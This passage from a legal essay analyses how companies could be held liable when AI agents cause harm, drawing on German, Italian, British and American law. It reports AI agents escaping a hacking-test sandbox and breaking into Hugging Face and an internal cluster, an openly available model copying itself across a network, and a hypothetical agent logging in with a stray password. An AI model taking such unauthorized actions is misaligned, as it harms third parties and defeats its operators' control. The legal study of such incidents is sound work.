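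The case then went back to Berlin, where a regional court confirmed the breach in June 2026, according to the data protection authority's statement, *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (BlnBDI, 2026). But the court cut the fine to €900,000, or about €5.50 per home. Lauwereys (2026), in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*, reports that the court credited the company for cooperating and working on a compliant system. Both sides could still appeal.

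The case shows that European law can require fault from a company without requiring it from any particular human. But the GDPR would be hard to use against OpenAI. The agents stole some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not decide that they should take it, so OpenAI may not have been the controller of that data. Hugging Face clearly was a controller of its users' data, and the GDPR obliges controllers to keep data secure. A regulator might therefore have an easier case against Hugging Face than against OpenAI.

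The *Deutsche Wohnen* approach could apply to AI agents only if legislators first wrote a duty that an AI company can breach. Several scholars have proposed other ways to hold an organization liable when no human has committed an offence.

### Deterring the machine

In *'Hard AI Crime': The Deterrence Turn* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor doubt that criminal law can solve the problem. They imagine an AI trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They call this a hard AI crime because a court could not legitimately punish anyone for it, human or artificial. They propose deterring the machine itself instead of looking for someone to blame, because an agent that weighs gains against losses will avoid crime if it counts the penalty as a large enough loss, even though it feels no shame.

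The July 2026 incident supports part of this idea, because the agents pursued what they thought would earn a good grade. But many of them misjudged how OpenAI would grade them, and a penalty has little effect on an agent that does not expect it. The developer also controls the agent's rewards and penalties, so the law would still need a way to make developers set them properly.

The incident may also not have been a hard AI crime. The designer Nerantzi and Sartor describe did everything possible, whereas OpenAI left its hacking tests unmonitored and resumed them after an escape. Organizational fault matters most in cases like this, where no individual is guilty of the crime but the company could have done better.

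### Diamantis: the AI's conduct and mind as the company's

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, argues that the law should extend respondeat superior to software, treating an AI system's conduct as that of a company that controls the system and benefits from it. Weigend quotes his definition of control, which includes the power to design an algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or "pull the plug".

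For the guilty mind, Diamantis borrows the extended mind thesis from philosophy. Under this thesis, a calculator or card index that someone relies on to think is part of that person's mind. Diamantis would likewise treat a company as knowing what its servers store and intending what its automated systems decide, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*. Slabe writes that a court applying this approach would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

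In the July case, a prosecutor could easily show control, because OpenAI designed the agents and the tests and could shut them down. Benefit would be slightly harder to show, because the break-in did not improve the agents' scores and some agents attacked OpenAI's own research cluster. But OpenAI ran the tests for its own purposes, which would probably be enough.

The number of agents involved and their written reasoning would also give a court plenty of evidence for inferring a state of mind. The court would have to decide what weight to give to other agents' refusal to join in. An employee's refusal to commit a crime does not excuse a colleague who commits it, and a court might treat agents the same way.

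Such evidence will often be harder to obtain. Slabe notes that METR, one of the groups that investigated the incident, has described such investigations as complex and expensive. A single disaster might also leave no pattern. If an agent shut down a hospital's network once, for reasons nobody could reconstruct, Diamantis's approach might fail when the public most wanted an answer.

Respondeat superior could also convict companies that did nothing wrong, since a developer with excellent containment and monitoring would be as guilty as one with neither. Weigend objects that this comes close to absolute liability, because a robot does not make blameworthy decisions that the law could transfer to its owner. But he accepts one of Diamantis's main arguments, that companies might replace employees with machines to escape liability if the law does nothing.

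### Bant: intent in the company's systems

Under Elise Bant's theory of Systems Intentionality, a court would infer the company's intent from the whole process the company set up, of which the AI agent is just one part, so it would not have to decide whether the agent has a mind.

A prosecutor in the July case would start with OpenAI's decisions to run the tests without its usual filters and monitors, and to resume them after the incident on 5 July. The staff who restarted the tests did not understand the significance of that incident, but under Bant's theory their ignorance would not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. The royal commission into Crown likewise did not treat the ignorance of the casino's staff as decisive.

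This evidence might support a charge of recklessness, but it does not show the intentional access that the American hacking offence requires, because the sandbox suggests that OpenAI wanted to keep the agents inside it.

The argument would be weaker still against Anthropic, which apparently intended its models to be offline. A prosecutor could make a stronger argument if Anthropic had learned of the live connection and left it in place.

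Bant's approach works best for a system that does the same thing every time, like Crown's method of recording deposits. A company that runs such a system for years can hardly claim to be surprised by the result. AI agents work out their own steps, so one may do something harmful that nobody could have predicted from the system's design.

The theory may also be too harsh on developers that study risks carefully. A developer that documents many ways its agents could escape, and then runs those agents, leaves much more evidence that it knew about the danger than one that never investigated. Unless courts also treat the choice not to investigate as evidence of the company's fault, they would encourage developers not to look for risks.

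### Ayres and Balkin: no intentions needed

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should use objective standards instead of looking for intent in the AI. These standards compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. If liability depends on intention, they point out, using AI could become a way to avoid it. The standards would apply to the people and organizations that design, deploy and use AI, since the software itself cannot be responsible.

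Ayres and Balkin accept two kinds of objective standard. The law can presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable results of what they do, or it can require them to take reasonable care. Under the presumption, the parties in the July case would argue about what OpenAI could foresee. After the escape on 5 July, OpenAI had reason to expect another one, but it is less clear that a reasonable developer would have expected an attack on Hugging Face. In criminal law, the presumption could also lead a court to convict a careless company of an intentional crime. A duty of reasonable care describes the failure more accurately.

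### Slabe: an offence triggered by harm

Slabe builds his proposal around such a duty. He starts from the British offence of failure to prevent fraud, but removes the human fraudster. The prosecutor would have to prove two things:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute, whatever the system knew or intended;
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

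The company would then escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe describes this as, in substance, a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove its innocence. He expects few convictions and hopes the offence would work mainly by changing how companies behave.

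He also argues that American law already contains the necessary ideas. In the *Dotterweich* case of 1943 and the *Park* case of 1975, the Supreme Court sided with prosecutors who had convicted senior officers after their employees broke the law, though an officer could defend himself by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea centred on that failure.

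Most of the prosecution's evidence would come from OpenAI's own account. The company has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Slabe's definition of deployment would cover the research model even though OpenAI never meant to release it. The court would then examine OpenAI's precautions, including why nobody was monitoring the tests and why they resumed in July. The Solothurn judges never reached those questions in the PostFinance case.

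The harm threshold could still defeat the prosecution if serious harm was avoided only by luck. Slabe does not propose a figure, and he describes the damage in the summer's incidents as contained. A threshold high enough to exclude minor mishaps might also exclude the break-in that prompted his proposal. Anthropic's incidents would be even less likely to qualify, since two of the first three organizations had not noticed anything.

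The opposite problem is that harm alone does not show wrongdoing. An AI purchasing agent might negotiate so well that a supplier goes bankrupt. A fleet of self-driving cars might be much safer than human drivers and still injure people every month. If harm alone were the trigger, the company in both cases would have to prove its precautions were reasonable, even though a human who did the same thing might have committed no crime. Requiring a predicate offence avoids this by limiting liability to conduct the law already forbids.

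Legislators could keep that advantage by requiring the physical part of an existing crime without its mental part. For hacking, the prosecutor would prove that the agent had entered a computer without authorization, which is easy to establish in the July case. The company could then use Slabe's defence. This would be somewhat less simple than Slabe's offence, which he designed so that prosecutors would never have to fit an AI system's conduct to the elements of a crime. But it would also cover Anthropic's intrusions without a separate test of how much damage they did.

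Weigend has more general doubts about using criminal law here. He thinks that robots are mostly beneficial, that companies already have commercial reasons to control them, and that criminal liability might discourage useful development. He suggests that society could instead accept some of the risk and compensate victims through insurance, and he thinks strict criminal liability would go too far. Krook, by contrast, proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks.

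Insurance would be a reasonable answer if compensation were the only aim, but a private settlement does not reveal whether the intruder's precautions were adequate. Weigend himself would allow criminal liability if a company could have avoided the harm with proper diligence, for example by supervising how a robot learns. Slabe's defence would protect the same careful company but require it to prove its diligence.

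Weigend wants to limit liability to cases where the company's human agents were at least negligent, but he also wants the special rules to apply when nobody can trace the malfunction to a particular human. These conditions are compatible only if a court can find negligence in the company's work as a whole without identifying who was negligent. The CJEU allows something close to this for data protection fines, but the Swiss courts require one person to have fulfilled every element of the offence.

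### The missing safeguard as the offence

Legislators could also make it an offence for a company to run a dangerous AI system without adequate safeguards, even if the system causes no harm. Lawyers call this an endangerment offence. Drunk driving is a familiar example, because a drunk driver commits an offence even without hitting anyone.

*AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) considers an offence of releasing an AI system with unlimited ability to learn and without sufficient safeguards. The main attraction of this offence is that a prosecutor would not have to prove what caused a particular harm. Proving causation can be very difficult when many people and companies helped build a system whose behaviour none of them can fully explain.

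German law already has a more limited version of an endangerment offence. A business owner who intentionally or negligently fails to supervise the business commits an administrative offence if proper supervision would have prevented a breach of the owner's duties or made it harder. The fine can reach €1 million if the breach is a crime. Unlike a true endangerment offence, this one requires that a breach has occurred. The Berlin court that referred the Deutsche Wohnen case also told the CJEU that the owner's failure to supervise is often impossible to prove.

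With such an offence, a prosecutor could have acted against OpenAI before the agents reached Hugging Face. They would have to prove only that the safeguards were inadequate, and could cite the missing monitors and the warning signs in May as evidence. Anthropic's live internet connection could also be an offence, whether or not the models had damaged anything. But both companies' failures happened in tests, so an offence limited to releasing a system might not cover them.

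A badly drafted endangerment offence could seriously damage safety testing. A responsible developer should find out what its models can do at their most dangerous, and that can mean switching off the filters. If disabling any safeguard were a crime, developers might decide that the safest legal choice was not to test. A better offence would consider all the precautions together, so that a developer could remove the filters if it had strong containment and someone monitoring the test. It would still not cover a developer that met every requirement but whose agents caused harm in a way that nobody had thought to prevent.

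Sachoulidou worries that such offences could slow the development of systems that improve by learning and lead legislators to criminalize too much. The main alternative she discusses is the doctrine of permissible risk, under which the law tolerates some danger from useful activities such as driving, even when everyone takes proper care. A victim may therefore sometimes have to bear a loss for which no one is to blame. Legislators would then have to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone has much experience with the technology. She also points out that most EU countries do not build AI systems and may lack the expertise to write the offence well. Italy went ahead in 2026 with an offence of omitting safety measures in high-risk AI.

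## Italy's 2026 offence of omitting safety measures in high-risk AI

Italy's Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 makes it a crime to leave out safety measures in some AI systems if this puts people or the state in danger. The decree took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The decree added article 437-bis to the Criminal Code, which allows courts to imprison individuals, and article 25-vicies to Decree 231, which allows them to punish the company as well. Victims who sue also get access to technical documents, and courts presume that a breach of the rules caused the damage.

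If an AI agent breaks into a computer, Decree 231's older hacking offences apply only if a human intended the break-in. The new offence, article 437-bis, punishes a person's failure to put safeguards in place, so prosecutors don't have to prove the agent's intent or knowledge. A human must still have committed an offence, but an engineer can commit this one without wishing anyone harm.

The Italian government sent a draft legislative decree to Parliament in June, then changed it before giving final approval on 4 August. The explanatory report attached to the *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) presents the criminal and civil rules as two ways of protecting people from the effects of AI systems. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, analyses the new crimes one by one. She worked from the June draft and the changes announced in August,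 so her account may differ from the published text in some details.

### The elements of the offence

Article 437-bis follows article 437, which punishes people who deliberately remove or fail to install protection against workplace accidents. It applies a similar idea to anyone who designs, trains, produces, markets or professionally uses a high-risk AI system and omits either the necessary human oversight or technical measures suited to preventing malfunctions and tampering. In software that runs a chemical plant, a technical measure might be a fixed limit on the pressure it can set, and human oversight might mean an operator who watches the readings and can shut the software down. Because the article covers design and training, a developer can commit the offence before releasing anything.

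The Criminal Code does not define a high-risk system. Courts have to turn to article 6 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, under which a system can qualify in two ways:

- it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under listed EU product laws and needs an outside body's assessment before sale;
- its use appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as critical infrastructure, education, employment, policing and the courts.

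A system with a use listed in Annex III is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it has little influence on the final decision. This exception never applies to systems that profile people.

To convict under article 437-bis, the prosecutor must show that omitting a safeguard created a concrete danger to someone's life or physical safety, to public safety or to the security of the state, but not that anyone was hurt. This makes the Italian offence narrower than drunk driving, which a prosecutor can prove without showing that the driver put anyone at real risk.

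The offence requires intent or gross negligence. An engineer who knowingly ships a system without a shutdown control acts intentionally. One who never checked for the control may be grossly negligent, but one who tested it properly and missed an obscure fault should not be.

The published decree sets prison terms of one to five years, or two to eight if the danger concerns the security of the state, according to NT+ Diritto. In the June draft, the longer terms also applied to dangers to public safety. According to Rinaldini, gross negligence reduces the sentence by a sixth to a third. A grossly negligent engineer who endangered someone's life could therefore go to prison for up to four years and two months.

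A separate paragraph applies to anyone who intentionally alters a high-risk system and so causes the same kinds of danger. The penalty is two to six years in prison, or three to ten if the alteration endangers the security of the state. The government included this paragraph mainly to cover outsiders who manipulate a system.

The final text changed how professional users are treated. Under the June draft, a hospital manager who used a diagnostic system could commit the same offence as the engineer who designed it. In August the government announced a separate rule for professional users who intentionally fail to arrange human oversight. This seems to mean that careless users do not commit the offence, and that users are not liable for missing technical safeguards that only the developer could have built.

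### The company's liability and its fine

The company is liable under the usual conditions of Decree 231. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* warns against reading article 25-vicies as imposing strict liability for any breach of the AI Act or any isolated algorithmic error. The offence must have served the company's interest or advantage. This should often be easy to show, since a company that omits safeguards can save on controls and staff or reach the market sooner.

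Rinaldini expects the decree's rule on unidentified offenders to be important for AI. Different people develop, supply, configure, use and supervise a system, so it can be hard to tell who left out a safeguard. But a prosecutor would still need to show that somebody was at least grossly negligent. Suppose twenty people at a developer each made a small mistake, and together the mistakes left an agent unsupervised. An Australian court could consider their conduct together under Australia's rule on collective negligence, but an Italian court probably could not, because none of the twenty would have committed the offence.

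This could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where staff who each knew some of the facts might have been only slightly careless even if the organization as a whole was badly at fault.

The fine is 600 to 1,000 units of €258 to €1,549 each, or about €155,000 to €1.55 million in total. Judges set the value of a unit according to the company's finances, so a large laboratory would probably pay the top rate, for a minimum fine of about €930,000. The decree's full discount for compensation and repairs before trial could reduce even the maximum fine to about €516,000.

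A laboratory with annual revenue of €10 billion would take in €1.55 million in less than an hour and a half. The AI Act's fines are much larger. For breaches of the main duties on high-risk systems, regulators can impose up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for the same laboratory would be €300 million. Italian legislators have tied fines to turnover for some other offences in Decree 231, but not for this one. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the criminal fine therefore adds very little financial deterrence to the fines regulators could already impose.

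The bans could cost a company more. A court can suspend or revoke licences connected with the offence, bar the company from public contracts, cut off subsidies and forbid it to advertise. The government left out a ban on carrying on the business itself, for reasons of proportionality. The effect of the other bans depends on what the company sells. A maker of hospital equipment could lose its main customers if it were barred from contracting with public hospitals, while an AI laboratory that sells subscriptions to private users around the world would be barely affected. The threat of prison may deter the laboratory's staff more than any of these sanctions would deter the company.

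Article 25-vicies also makes companies liable for an existing deepfake offence. Article 612-quater of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to harm someone by spreading, without their consent, AI-made fake images, videos or voices of them that look or sound real. The company's fine is 200 to 700 units. The offence applies whether or not the system is high-risk, but it requires intent. If an agent made and posted a deepfake on its own initiative, the prosecutor would again be unable to identify a guilty human.

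### A hiring tool, an insulin pump and an escaped agent

Rinaldini gives the example of a company that uses AI to filter job applications or assess candidates. Employment is one of the areas in Annex III, so the tool may well be high-risk. If it ranks applicants by profiling them, the exception for minor influence cannot apply.

Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects everyone over 50, and its developer never tested for this. Even if the developer was grossly negligent and the applicants suffered losses, there is no offence under article 437-bis, because nobody's life or physical safety was in danger. The AI Act treats hiring tools as high-risk largely because they can violate people's rights, while the Italian offence covers physical danger and threats to the state.

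A different hiring tool could meet the test. Software that selects train drivers, for example, might put passengers in concrete danger if it ignored failed eyesight tests. The developer could then be guilty through gross negligence. The railway, as a professional user, would be at risk of liability mainly if its managers had intentionally omitted human checks.

A medical device fits the offence much better. One example is software that sets the dose in an insulin pump and that an outside body must assess before sale. To meet a launch date, the developer skips the tests on doses for children. In one hospital the pump calculates a dose that could kill a child, and a nurse notices in time. The missing tests put the child in concrete danger, even though nobody was hurt. If the head of engineering knew that her team had skipped the tests, she could be guilty of the intentional offence, and the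 early launch would count as an advantage to the company.

The doctors who used the pump would be less exposed to prosecution under the final form of the offence, unless they intentionally failed to supervise the pump. Maiello (2025), which predates the draft, asks whether heavy use of AI could lead to more defensive medicine, in which doctors choose treatments partly to protect themselves legally. The separate rule for professional users should reduce that risk, although doctors can still commit other offences if their carelessness injures a patient.

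For the third case, suppose that agents like OpenAI's escape from a hacking test, enter the network of a hospital in Milan, and switch off the monitors in intensive care. This would clearly endanger lives in Italy. A prosecutor could also argue strongly for gross negligence if, after an earlier escape, the laboratory had resumed its tests without monitoring them.

The prosecution would probably fail anyway, because the agents are unlikely to count as high-risk systems. Rinaldini explains that classification depends on each system's purpose and actual use. A general-purpose agent in a hacking test is not a safety component of a product, and its developer did not intend it for any of the uses in Annex III. Hacking a hospital does not make it a medical device. The court might therefore never consider why nobody was monitoring the test.

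A prosecution over the break-in at Hugging Face would fail on another ground, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents put anyone's life at risk.

The same agent could fall under the offence if an electricity company used it as a safety component in running the grid. It would then probably be high-risk, and omitting safeguards could be a crime. Article 437-bis therefore covers some agents in deployment but largely does not cover the laboratory test.

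Italian legislators could have closed part of this gap by also making it an offence to omit the precautions that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act has separate rules for this category, which is meant for the most capable models, and requires their developers to assess and reduce the dangers. Italy would still have had to decide how far to cover models that a developer keeps for its own research, since the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

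### Meta's objections and the fear of strict liability

Meta criticized the June draft in a submission to two committees of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Parliament. The submission, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act*, focuses on the phrase "suitable technical measures". Neither the draft nor any official standard specified which measures were suitable, so a judge would decide only after something had gone wrong. Meta argued that this breached the constitutional rule that people must be able to know in advance what is criminal. It said a company could face prosecution even if it had met every requirement of the AI Act, obtained certification and installed strong safeguards.

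Timing strengthens this objection. The draft referred to safety measures "prescribed" for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties on those systems until 2 December 2027, according to Meta. For more than a year, Italy will therefore have a criminal offence without the detailed duties that would help define it. A defendant could argue that nobody had yet prescribed the measure she left out. The argument would be weaker for the insulin pump, because medical device law already requires manufacturers to control risks.

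Meta also objected to the draft's use of "anyone", because the AI Act gives each company duties that match its role. Several companies in one group might face prosecution for the same omission, even if only one had controlled the system. The separate rule for professional users only partly addresses this concern. The draft also did not define "altering" a system, and Meta feared the term could include software updates and routine testing. That fear seems exaggerated for ordinary updates, since the alteration must be intentional and cause a concrete danger.

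Other parts of the submission are less convincing. Meta said the new offence carried three to ten years in prison, but that range applies only to the most serious form of altering a system. It also said that companies faced every ban in Decree 231, whereas Rinaldini reports that the government left out the ban on carrying on the business. Meta complained that compliance with the AI Act is not a defence, but the rule it cited concerns civil claims. In a criminal trial, careful compliance would be good evidence that a developer had not been grossly negligent.

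Meta's claim that Italy stood alone was better supported. Denmark was the only other EU country that had attached criminal provisions to the AI Act by then, and those provided only for fines. Meta warned that if engineers and compliance staff risked prison under an uncertain standard, companies might cut back what their systems could do in Italy. A company might also keep engineers who work on the riskiest systems out of the country, which would not improve safety.

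Rinaldini supports the decision to limit the offence to high-risk systems and concrete dangers. But even a diligent developer can struggle to predict what a complex system will do, and technical standards change quickly. She fears that if courts interpret gross negligence too broadly, they would create strict liability in practice, contrary to the constitutional principle that criminal responsibility is personal.

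Hindsight could produce that result without any change in the law. After an accident, an expert can usually name a safeguard that would have prevented it, and that safeguard may look obvious by the time of the trial. The company is especially exposed because, under article 437-bis, the missing safeguard is both the crime and the best evidence that the company was badly organized. When an employee pays a bribe, by contrast, the prosecutor has to prove the bribe and, separately, the weak controls that allowed it. A judge who finds that a safeguard was missing may too readily assume that the company was badly organized, even if it had sound procedures that one engineer ignored.

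According to Rinaldini's account of the explanatory report, the government answers that the offence targets only violations that can really endanger life, safety or the state, not every breach of a regulatory duty. It set the threshold at gross negligence so that ordinary mistakes would not be criminal, following the model of a 2017 law on medical liability.

The 2017 law protects health workers who followed recognized clinical guidelines suited to the patient, which gives courts a standard for judging their conduct. AI developers do not yet have equivalent guidelines, so the comparison with medicine is limited. Until they do, judges and the court's experts will have to decide whether a developer's fault was "gross" based on their own view of what a competent developer would have done.

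Meta proposed a stricter test, under which people would be guilty only if they breached a specific duty that the AI Act placed on them. Developers would then know what the law required of them. But a developer could ignore a danger it knew about without committing the offence, provided no rule mentioned it. OpenAI's staff saw an agent using a forbidden message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a legislator would have had trouble writing a duty about that in advance. Courts could instead treat compliance with the AI Act as strong evidence of care, and let a prosecutor rebut it by showing that the developer knew of a serious danger and did nothing.

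## Which company answers: developer, deployer or user

Usually one company trains the model behind an AI agent, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product. Italy's new offence can apply at each of these stages. Most organizational fault laws instead start from an individual wrongdoer, and a company is liable only if it has the required link to that person.

### Working for a company, and benefiting it

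In the UK, the wrongdoer must be an associated person, meaning someone who performs services for the company. An AI agent that books a haulier's deliveries is not an associated person because it is not a person in law, although a freelance dispatcher who does the same work clearly is.

English civil law has a similar obstacle. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain that a company cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool itself cannot be liable. The company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly. A prosecutor could also look for a human behind the tool, but that person must have committed the predicate offence, and carelessness is not enough for bribery or fraud.

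Companies are legal persons, so a supplier can be an associated person of its customer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and responds to a customer's requests arguably performs a service, whereas one that sells a copy of its software looks more like a seller of goods. But treating the supplier as an associated person makes the customer answer for the supplier's offences, even though the supplier usually knows far more about the model.

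The other common way to link an offence to a company is through benefit. Italy requires the offence to serve the company's interest or advantage, and the British fraud offence requires the associated person to intend a benefit. Benefit can be hard to prove because an agent may pursue its assigned goal in a way that harms its operator, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked one of the company's own research clusters. Intended benefit is even harder to prove because it is unclear whether an agent can intend anything.

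If Italian judges treated harms caused by AI agents as they treat fatal accidents, the money a company saved by not monitoring its agent would count as an advantage. This would make the advantage test easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Every company in a supply chain saves something by leaving a control to the others, so the test would do little to help a court decide which of them is liable.

### One agent, three companies

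Suppose company A trains a general-purpose model. Company B, a small software firm, adapts it into an agent that schedules deliveries. Company C, a haulier, runs the agent and tells it to get the lorries unloaded as early as possible. Company D owns a busy warehouse with an online booking system.

One night D has no morning slots left. The agent finds an old administrator password for D's system in C's emails, logs in and cancels other hauliers' bookings. It also corrupts the database, and D has to close for two days. Nobody at A, B or C told the agent to do this.

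| Company | Controls it could have applied | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|
| A, the developer | Train the model not to use passwords it finds; test for that habit; if the model runs on A's servers, watch for intrusions and cut off access | How the model behaved in tests, but probably not which systems C's agent could reach |
| B, which adapted the model | Restrict the agent to approved accounts; require a person to approve cancellations; test the finished product | A's documentation, its own test results and other customers' complaints |
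| C, which ran the agent | Keep old passwords out of the agent's reach; supervise it overnight; stop it | That it had no right to use D's password, but little about the model's training |

The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that a provider should bear more of the liability when it knows things about a system's testing and training data that the operator does not. If A's tests had shown the model using stray passwords in one run in fifty, and A had left this out of its documentation, A would be mainly at fault.

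Small changes to the facts would shift the blame. If A had published the finding and B had still let the agent log in anywhere, B would seem more at fault. If B had required a person to approve cancellations, and C's dispatchers had turned that step off because the requests woke them at night, most of the blame would fall on C.

More than one company can also be at fault. The developer might assume that the deployer will restrict the agent's logins, while the deployer assumes that the developer has trained the dangerous behavior out of the model, and the user assumes that a product on sale must be safe. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls this the "many hands problem" and cites research suggesting that companies may create it strategically. A court could discourage this by treating the handover between companies as part of what each company must organize. The developer would then need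 a procedure for telling the deployer about dangerous test results, and the deployer would need one for asking about them.

Mukherjee and Chang (2025) argue in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* that an agent and its user adapt to each other, so it may be impossible to separate what each contributed. This is a serious problem in copyright, where someone has to decide who created what, but it matters less for organizational fault. A court could ask which precautions each company left out and whether they would have helped, without having to divide the agent's plan between A's training and C's instructions.

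### Kolt's test

Kolt proposes dividing liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A company's ability to prevent harm depends on its access to information, such as safety test results, and on its power to change the agent's design or operation.

Kolt prefers this test to one based on culpability, which might let companies escape liability by pointing to the agent's autonomy. Ordinary agency law could make this problem worse by rewarding companies that don't control their AI at all, since an employer's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the employer has. Kolt's test removes that incentive as long as courts consider the control a company could have had as well as the control it used.

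In the warehouse case, the two parts of the test point to different companies. B could have prevented the damage with one restriction on logins, but a small firm may be unable to pay for two lost days at a large warehouse. A can easily pay, but it was furthest from the event. Kolt gives no formula for weighing the two parts against each other.

Considering who can pay makes sense for damages, since D needs compensation. It makes less sense for a criminal conviction, because wealth is not itself a fault, even if it may mean that a company could have afforded better precautions. Organizational fault laws could therefore adopt the part about prevention and leave the part about resources to civil courts and insurers.

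Kolt also draws on an American rule that makes an employer liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. He suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule comes close to organizational fault and would not require the agent to have a guilty mind.

He is more doubtful about another rule, which requires more care from agents with special skills. Applied to AI, this rule could lead rich developers to avoid specialized products and leave them to companies with fewer resources, like B, whose agents might be less safe.

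### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding legal statement on liability for AI harms. It covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. The law firm Bristows noted that the consultation draft excluded criminal law. The statement directly addresses how to divide responsibility along a supply chain.

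The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the chain, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). For example, B might promise to reimburse A for any claims. That promise would not bind D, which never agreed to it, or stop a prosecutor from charging A.

Where no contract applies, the main basis for liability is negligence. The taskforce thinks that careless users and developers of narrow applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but that developers of general-purpose models usually are not liable for harm from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use. In the warehouse case, this suggests that B and C are more likely to be liable than A, which gives A another reason to leave specialized products to others.

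The statement is less favourable to developers when an AI system acts autonomously. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the statement's conclusion that a "developer and/or deployer" would very probably be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This wording does not settle which company would pay. The taskforce says that much depends on the system's capabilities, its autonomy and the supervision it received or should have received.

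Much also depends on what counts as an act of the same kind. D would describe the agent's act as using access nobody had given it, which is a known danger. A would describe it as cancelling rival hauliers' bookings with a password from an old email, which hardly anyone would predict. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) favours the broader description, because negligence law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens. The paper adds that published incidents have made it harder for companies to say they did not expect agents to exceed their instructions. Kolt questions whether the foreseeability requirement suits AI agents at all.

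For deliberate misuse, however, the taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable for a stabbing. If C's manager had told the agent to break into D's system, A and B would probably not be liable unless the agent was obviously dangerous or they should have used their power to prevent the misuse.

The final statement also covers harm with several causes. In its example, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe it, two waste plants, one with human staff and one run by AI, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river. Together they push pollution over a threshold that neither would have crossed alone. A court could hold that each materially contributed to the damage. D might use the same argument if it could show that A's training and B's missing restriction both contributed to the harm. A court could also reduce D's damages because D had left an old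 password active.

In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, Whittaker, a solicitor who belonged to the taskforce's expert group, says the hardest open questions concern highly autonomous systems and how to establish causation when nobody can see how a system reached its decision. The liability of developers of general-purpose systems also depends heavily on which uses they could foresee. English product liability, which does not require fault, probably does not cover pure software, though the Law Commission is reviewing this. If A, B and C had all taken reasonable care, D would therefore probably have to bear its own loss.

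### Use inside the laboratory

Before a model is released, its developer may be the only company that deploys and uses it. Responsibility is then easier to assign, because one company has all the test results and can apply every control. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* considers the Hugging Face attack in light of the taskforce's statement. The firm expects judges to reject the excuse that "the AI did it" and to look at foreseeability and reasonable care.

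Some duties begin only when a company sells or releases a product. A lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, may show how far existing law covers earlier stages. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the company's public statements about safety were misleading.

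Internal testing can still involve other companies. If A hired a contractor to build its test environment, the contractor could be A's associated person because it would be performing services for A. But if the contractor carelessly left an internet connection open, that mistake would not be a predicate offence under the British laws, and the two companies might disagree over whether the contractor or A's instructions were to blame.

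### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. If A had released its model this way, it could not have monitored C's agent or shut it down, and it might not even have known that B and C existed.

Before releasing the model, A could still have removed dangerous material from the training data, tested how easily someone could strip out the safeguards, or decided against release. If a court assessed A's ability to prevent harm as of the night of the break-in, A would benefit from having given up control. The court could remove that benefit by assessing A's ability as of the day of release. It would then judge A by what A could have discovered at the time, without making A answer for every later modification.

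B and C would have to do more themselves, because nobody further up the chain could monitor the agent for them. Sometimes there may be no identifiable B or C. Blycha and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. To simplify the task, the researchers had made each machine trivial to break into. An agent that copied itself like this outside a laboratory could not be shut down centrally, and investigators might never find out who had started it. The original developer might then be the only company they could identify, even if it had taken every sensible precaution before release.

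### A legal entity for the agent

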